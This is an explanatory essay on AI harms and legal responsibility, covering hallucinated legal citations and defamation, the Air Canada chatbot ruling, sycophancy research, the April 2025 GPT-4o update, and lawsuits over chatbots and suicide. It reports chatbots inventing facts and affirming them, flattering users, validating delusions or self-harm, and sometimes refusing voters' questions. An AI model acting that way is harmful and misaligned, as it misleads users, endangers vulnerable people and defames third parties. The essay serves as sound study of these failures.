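Researchers documented the problem years before they had this theory. In 2018 Anna Rohrbach, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues found that photo-captioning software mentioned objects that weren't there, often because such objects usually appear in similar scenes. They also found that models with better scores on the standard tests did not always invent fewer objects.

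In 2020 Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google asked people to check one-sentence summaries that several models had written of BBC news articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained something the article didn't support. When a model added information from outside the article, that information was wrong over 90% of the time. The models were far weaker than today's, and the human-written summaries in the same collection also contained a lot of unsupported material. But the study was a published warning that fluent text could be false.

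On November 15, 2022, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, with a warning on its website that language models can hallucinate. Users soon got it to produce fake papers credited to real scientists, and Meta withdrew the demo after three days.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Its announcement acknowledged that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and added that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models improved, because users would come to trust them. This is another example of automation complacency. OpenAI had described it before most of the harms below, so the company could dispute only how specifically it had foreseen them.

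### Current error rates

Chatbots now often search the web before answering, which helps prevent false statements. But a search may find nothing useful or only an old page, and the model may still answer without good evidence.

Before the American elections of November 2026, researchers ran a large test of seven chatbots and AI search tools, using questions taken from popular Google searches (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

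*AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) includes an example in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. According to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for software developers. The non-profit that ran the test says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

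The 13.9% can include errors that chatbots repeated from old web pages as well as ones they invented, but either kind can make a voter miss a deadline. The differences between products suggest that the worst performers had room to improve.

Invented references, the fault Galactica was criticized for, are now common in real papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of the references from 2025 cite works that don't exist. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

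### Invented court cases

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, so the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to provide copies, and they filed text that ChatGPT had also written. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes.

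*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recounts that Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned the two lawyers in June 2023, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He fined them $5,000. Castel objected that they hadn't checked the cases and then stood by the cases after the court had questioned them, but he had no objection to lawyers using AI for research.

The lawyers were best placed to catch this error. They had a professional duty to read what they cited, and searching a legal database would have taken minutes. OpenAI could foresee that ChatGPT would invent references, but it couldn't check every brief. Because ChatGPT had no way to look up cases at the time, OpenAI could have trained it not to cite any. Users would then have lost the genuine citations too.

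Hicks says most later cases involve people representing themselves. They have no legal training and may not know that a well-formatted citation can be fake, so the developer is much better placed than they are to foresee the problem. Some of the people harmed never used a chatbot. A database kept by Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, includes a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on invented authorities. In another entry, Georgia's Supreme Court threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case after a prosecutor and a judge used invented citations.

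Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Langham (2026) gives his US totals as 11 in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to late July. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

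New cases of hallucinations in legal filings now seem to be falling. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin had logged 2,334 cases worldwide by late November. He had logged 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 by then for the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would reach about 200. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

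The fall is probably real but smaller than it looks, because many cases enter the database late. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025. The current figures imply 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin has since added more than 200 old ones. The errors are also getting harder to spot. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) describes a shift from invented cases to false quotations and misstatements of law, which a judge may miss because the cited case exists.

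Tools built for lawyers have the same fault. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that look up real documents before answering hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The tests date from 2024, so current products may do better, but entries from April 2026 in Charlotin's database still name such products. Because these products are sold for legal research, lawyers are more justified in trusting them than in trusting a general chatbot, and the developers have less excuse for not checking that the cases exist.

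Publicity didn't prevent these errors. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that the *Mata* story would make lawyers more careful, but in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025) he called that assumption naive. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating" despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges. If Charlotin is right about the recent fall, better models have done more to reduce these errors than the warnings did.

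### A refund Air Canada did not offer

On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Air Canada's policy excluded claims made after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

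In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal said customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

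Nobody established what kind of chatbot Air Canada used, though people often cite the case as an example of hallucination. The airline didn't explain how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older system giving a badly written scripted answer. The decision is better evidence about who is responsible for what a chatbot says than about how language models fail.

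Air Canada, as the deployer, was best placed to foresee and prevent the error because it knew its own policy and could have made the chatbot quote it. A developer that sells chatbots to hundreds of companies can't know each one's refund rules, but it can foresee that some answers will be wrong and provide a way to check them against the company's documents. Air Canada gave no evidence of how it had tested the chatbot, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how much testing would have been enough. A company with good records of its testing might do better in a similar case, especially since the decision doesn't bind other courts.

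### False statements about people

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl gave ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked about the case. According to the ABA Journal, ChatGPT first answered that it couldn't open the link. After further questions, it described a suit accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and never published it. Walters later sued OpenAI for defamation, and his *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* calls the embezzlement case nonexistent.

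The Georgia court at first let the suit go ahead (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward*), but Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's disclaimers and knew that ChatGPT made things up. The law professor Eric Goldman quotes much of her reasoning in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. According to the AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed.

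Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would make such errors. Cason answered that this standard would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistake "no matter the care it took". As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. He did not challenge an expert's testimony that OpenAI led the industry in its efforts to reduce errors, and conceded he had suffered no actual damages.

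Cason was right that foreseeing a kind of error doesn't by itself make a developer negligent, and Walters offered no evidence of a precaution that OpenAI should have taken. A better-prepared plaintiff might have argued that a model shouldn't summarise a document just after responding that it can't open it. Goldman also notes that relying on industry standards has a weakness, because OpenAI is large enough to set them more or less by itself.

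Riehl was well placed to spot this error, and did. Walters could do nothing to prevent it, and OpenAI could only have guarded against errors of that kind in general. That changes once the person concerned complains, because the developer has then been told of a specific falsehood about them.

James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own description, makes that argument in a suit against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that the summaries falsely described him as serving a life sentence and at one point cited a Wikipedia article that didn't contain the claim. He also alleges that they kept making false claims until at least late September 2026, long after he had told Google. A judge let part of the case proceed that month. Keene is known for befriending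 a convicted kidnapper in prison, so the software may have attached the other man's sentence to him. If he proves that Google knew, Google will have difficulty arguing that it couldn't have foreseen that the false claims would continue. It could at least have stopped showing AI summaries for searches on his name.

In July 2026, Google also failed to end a similar suit by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual attempt to prove actual malice with the chatbot's own alleged statements about Google. Such statements seem to be weak evidence of what Google knew, because the chatbot can invent facts. A German court has already held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, though Google is contesting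 the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

### Whether a disclaimer is enough

The case for disclaimers is that they are true, take little effort to add, and let adults use an imperfect tool at their own risk. If developers had to pay for every false answer, they might withdraw products that people find useful. Specific warnings can also work well. ChatGPT's reply to Riehl included a warning that it couldn't open the link, which gave him good reason to doubt the summary that followed.

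A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is much weaker, because it appears with true and false answers alike. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are false and each answer takes five minutes to check. A user has to check about 50 answers to find one error, which takes more than four hours, and most people will stop long before that. Now suppose the chatbot flags the 10% of its answers that it is least sure of, and these contain three-quarters of the errors. A user who checks only the flagged answers finds an error in about every seven, which takes about 33 minutes. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answer is right, so such flags are at least feasible.

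A disclaimer also does not protect people who never saw it, such as the subject of a false accusation or the client of a careless lawyer. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits are effectively over. American product-liability law is, in principle, less favorable to developers. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of that law, a warning is generally no substitute for a reasonable safer design that would remove much of the risk.

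A disclaimer is therefore most convincing as a precaution when the user understands it, can easily check the answer and is the only person who stands to lose. These conditions hold when someone uses a chatbot to look for ideas, but not when an airline uses one to answer questions about its own fares or a search engine describes a named person to the public. The airline or search company can quote a source, check the answer against it or decline to answer.

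Chatbots that decline to answer can also leave voters uninformed. In the voting test, 32% of the Spanish-language questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Voters who asked in Spanish were less exposed to false deadlines, but many of them didn't get the correct one either. A link to the election office's page would have helped them more, but only 15% of the links to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish.

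## Chatbots and users in distress

A chatbot can do harm by agreeing with someone who is suicidal, delusional or planning violence. People tend to treat fluent text as if a person had written it, so they confide in the program and take its answers seriously. Developers also train chatbots partly on which answers users like, and users often like answers that agree with them. If someone says that the neighbours are sending coded messages with their curtains, a chatbot may offer to help decode them, whereas a friend would look doubtful and perhaps ring a relative.

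### Confiding in a program

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for patterns in what the user typed and rearranged the words. When a user typed "It seems that you hate me", it matched the pattern "you ... me", kept the word in between, and printed "What makes you think I hate you". Even so, it was hard to convince some users that ELIZA wasn't human. Weizenbaum wrote that the program showed how easily a computer can create an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of judgment worth trusting, and that "a certain danger lurks there".

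In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published ten years after ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had tried the program and soon asked him to leave the room. She had watched him work on it for months, so she knew it was only a program. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". "Delusional" seems too strong for someone who only wanted privacy, but he was right that people confide in a program even when they know it is one.

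Replika, a companion app released in 2017, offers users an artificial friend or partner. In 2022 Linnea Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 posts from an online forum for Replika users and found that some had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot, partly because they felt it had needs of its own and that they had to meet them. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

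The first reports of serious harm soon followed. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot named Eliza on the app Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. That August the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. In October an English judge sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail, who had gone to Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill the Queen. Chail had told his Replika companion that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. By the end of 2023, developers could have read a warning or a news report about each of the harms in the lawsuits below.

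In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would close its helpline, while promoting Tessa, a chatbot meant to prevent eating disorders. Researchers had built Tessa with prewritten answers, and in a randomised trial with about 700 women it had reduced worries about weight and shape. In May the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice, such as how many calories to cut each day, which is dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The association withdrew Tessa the next day. Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, had added generative AI to its system in 2022, and the association said that nobody had consulted it about the change. The trial had tested only the earlier version, and the association didn't know that the chatbot it was promoting was different.

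### Experiments on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, measured it by having a model write short introductions in which imaginary users stated an opinion. They added a question on which people disagree and counted how often the answer matched the user's opinion. The largest model's answers matched more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language research. Larger models agreed with users more than smaller ones did. Training on human feedback did not reduce sycophancy, but it can't be the only cause, because models agreed with users even without that training.

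Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues, also mainly at Anthropic, tested five commercial assistants in October 2023. In one experiment they asked factual questions and then challenged the answers with "Are you sure?" Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. In another experiment, the assistants commented more favourably on a piece of writing when the user claimed to like it.

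Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for use in training. Other things being equal, an answer that matched the user's views was up to about 6% more likely to be preferred. Training applies this small bias repeatedly. The researchers then tested a preference model, which learns from such comparisons and stands in for human judges during training. Given a common misconception, it rated a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a brief correct one 95% of the time. Optimizing answers more strongly for this model's ratings increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

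Neither paper tested people in distress. To predict the harm, a developer had to combine these experiments with what people already knew about companion apps. That isn't a difficult step, especially for a company whose product attracts lonely users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of an update that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29, 2025), attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed three days later and is much more informative.

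During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The model then becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The April update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

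Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.76 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though nobody intended this.

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

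| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly misuse by malicious people, but also answers about suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Experts chatting with the model | Whether its behaviour seemed helpful, respectful and in line with OpenAI's rules | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
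| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. The expert testers did not flag it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. Yet OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The company was also researching emotional reliance but had not included it in its release checks. The user trial was a particularly poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that had distorted the training, so a flattering model would pass easily.

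OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because it had good test results and users in the trial had liked it. OpenAI now says this was "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

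About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with slogans celebrating hunger. Nobody has established how many people the update harmed during those few days.

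OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics look good. It also wrote that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. That change is its best excuse for missing the problem, though it had already considered personal crises common enough to test answers about suicide. The mechanism behind the sycophancy was foreseeable, because Sharma and colleagues had described it 18 months before the update.

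### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that about 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group.

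The post gave no total number of users, but Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* put it at more than 800 million a week:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

The same calculation gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are rough. OpenAI notes that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Multiplying the figures by 52 would also overstate the yearly total, since many of the same people presumably return each week. But even if three-quarters of the 1.2 million were false alarms, 300,000 people a week would remain. OpenAI calls such conversations "extremely rare", which is true for any one user, but a developer with 800 million users can still expect many of them.

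OpenAI also improved GPT-5's answers between the August and October versions. In difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 77% to 91%. For severe mental-health symptoms such as psychosis and mania, it rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so 27% is far below the rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a good answer is partly a matter of opinion. Still, gains this large within a few months suggest that many of the earlier failures were preventable.

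### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, summarises Megan Garcia's allegations. The judge had to assume at this stage that they were true, and no court has tested them at trial. According to the allegations, the founders of Character.AI had earlier built a chatbot called LaMDA at Google and wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety policies. Google employees had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text, which is close to what Weizenbaum had written in 1966. The founders then left and launched Character.AI. The app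 was rated for ages 12 and over, and many of its characters insisted that they were real people. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, wrote in a journal that he could not go a single day without one of them.

If these allegations are true, the founders had notice of the danger from their own employer. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she wrote that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), by Garcia's lawyers, called the ruling historic. But Conway held only that Garcia had alleged such a risk, not proved it. The defendants had mostly argued that chatbot output is protected speech and that the app isn't a product. MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's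 suicide* (2025) reports that Conway dismissed a claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress because the alleged conduct was not outrageous enough.

Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that such early wins may give plaintiffs false hope. This case won't resolve that question, because the families suing Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters two months earlier. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy protection, and its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

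### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had been using GPT-4o, died by suicide in April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic version it later withdrew. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from his family (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Their complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that nothing stopped the conversations.

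OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. TechSpot reports that the company blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, and pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services and people he trusted. He also told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in his life. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes his chats selectively.

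"Unforeseeable use" is the weakest part of this answer. A company that forbids users from asking about self-harm and tests its models' answers about suicide has foreseen that some users will ask. OpenAI's arguments about causation are stronger. The 100 referrals are evidence of a precaution, and a jury could decide that nothing ChatGPT did made the difference. But the referrals also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, where a distressed person is most likely to need them. A week later, it announced plans to send conversations showing acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more consistently, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported.

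By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over psychological harm, injury or death, as Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. In December 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

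### Two shootings

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack and helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A survivor has since filed a separate suit (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

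On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the state considers ChatGPT dangerous and alleges that it led some users to kill themselves and played a part in mass shootings. The state also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable.

OpenAI could certainly foresee that one of its hundreds of millions of users would plan a shooting, but whether it could have identified this man depends on what he typed. If hunters or worried students also ask each of the questions he asked, OpenAI has a good argument that no reasonable system would have singled him out.

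That argument is much harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, most of them at a school. Months earlier she had described mass violence to ChatGPT in graphic detail. According to Dupré, OpenAI considered warning the police but closed her account instead, and she opened another. The company therefore had notice of her in particular, though not necessarily of a specific plan.

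OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss these suits too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that the company argues it has no special duty to warn, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. California's Supreme Court created that duty in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did so. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

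There are good reasons not to make a chatbot company report every violent fantasy. Suppose it finds 10,000 accounts a year that describe violence in detail, and five belong to future attackers. Reporting them all would send the police to 9,995 people who would never have attacked anyone, including novelists and people with intrusive thoughts. Some of these people would stop confiding in anything. But OpenAI had judged one user dangerous enough to ban, and it could have tried harder to keep her from coming back without invading anyone else's privacy. This might not have prevented the shooting, since she could have used a competitor's chatbot or none.

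### Did the chatbots cause the harm?

Many chatbot users will die by suicide even if chatbots have no effect on suicide risk. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week. The real number may differ substantially, because ChatGPT's users aren't representative of the world's population. But a list of people who confided in a chatbot and then died by suicide can't show that the chatbot changed the outcome.

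National statistics can't rule out that chatbots cause suicides. By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, scattered over many countries, and nobody would notice the change. Nor would anyone notice if it prevented that many deaths by lowering the risk by 1%.

Researchers have trouble separating cause from effect in studies of users. In 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to different kinds of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend, so the reason may be that lonely people talk to chatbots more.

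Some evidence also suggests that chatbots can help. Bethanie Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 said it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group and couldn't include anyone who had died. A 2025 trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, was a better test. Researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to use Therabot or wait, and symptoms of depression clearly fell more among those who used it. Staff supervised the conversations, so the trial is better evidence for carefully built products than for ChatGPT.

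These benefits count when a court weighs the burden of a precaution. A chatbot that ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide would prevent some harm but also cut off people who are helped by talking, possibly at night when nobody else is awake. It is much harder to see a benefit in providing information about suicide methods or discouraging a teenager from telling his parents.

To meet the but-for test, a plaintiff must show that the chatbot caused one particular death, not that chatbots raise the suicide rate. The plaintiff also has unusual evidence, a full record of the conversations. If a user wrote that he wanted to tell his mother, and the chatbot dissuaded him, a jury can weigh that exchange directly. Defendants will point to earlier illness, earlier attempts and other people's failures. American courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause,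 with some exceptions.

### What regulators have done

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, so they didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could become important because they should show what each company had measured by a known date.

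States moved faster. Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have such a procedure and publish it. When they know a user is a child, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. The California law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An operator covered by these laws can hardly argue that it couldn't have foreseen suicidal users, since it must have a procedure for them.

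Both states also require companies to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, and in some cases to repeat this every three hours. The reminder should help a child whose chatbot has claimed to be real. It will probably help most adults less, because they already know they are talking to a program, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that federal law should require companies to test chatbots for children's safety before releasing them, which it says the law still doesn't do. The group cites an October 2026 assessment in which Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". In test conversations about suicide, eating disorders and delusions, the product did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional.

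## Face matching and fraud detection that accuse the wrong people

Unlike chatbot users, people harmed by face matching or fraud detection usually haven't chosen to use the system, and many learn that it exists only when police or benefit officials accuse them. Both kinds of system search through many innocent people for a few guilty ones, so even a low error rate produces many false accusations.

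### The arithmetic of false accusations

Suppose police compare a photograph of a thief with a database of 10 million photographs, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. The search will produce about 10 false matches. If the thief is also in the database and the software finds him, the police have about 11 candidates, only one of whom is the thief. If the thief isn't in the database, all the candidates are innocent.

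Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) write in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* that modern software can achieve a rate of one false match per million on the kind of photographs governments use, while missing fewer than 1% of true matches. So even software that works about as well as it can will produce the 10 innocent candidates.

Fraud detection has the same problem. Suppose a benefit office receives a million claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 95% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims:

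fraudulent claims flagged = 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

honest claims flagged = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

The detector classifies 95% of all claims correctly, but about 84% of the claims it flags are honest. The office would have to cut the share of honest claims it flags from 5% to just under 1% for even half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent.

The flags are still useful because about 16% of flagged claims are fraudulent, compared with 1% of all claims, so investigators who start with them will find fraud much faster. People get hurt when officials treat a flag as proof. Introductory statistics courses teach the calculation behind the 16% figure, so a police force or benefit office can't plausibly call the false accusations unforeseeable.

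### Who gets matched wrongly

Face-matching software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. The operator can set a threshold, the minimum score for two faces to count as a match. With a higher threshold, the software makes fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

In criminal investigations, police often use no similarity threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50 (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*). Every search for someone who isn't in the database therefore produces false candidates.

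*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is the best-known early evidence of unequal error rates. They tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising them, and Grother and colleagues complain that people often cite such results as if they measured face recognition.

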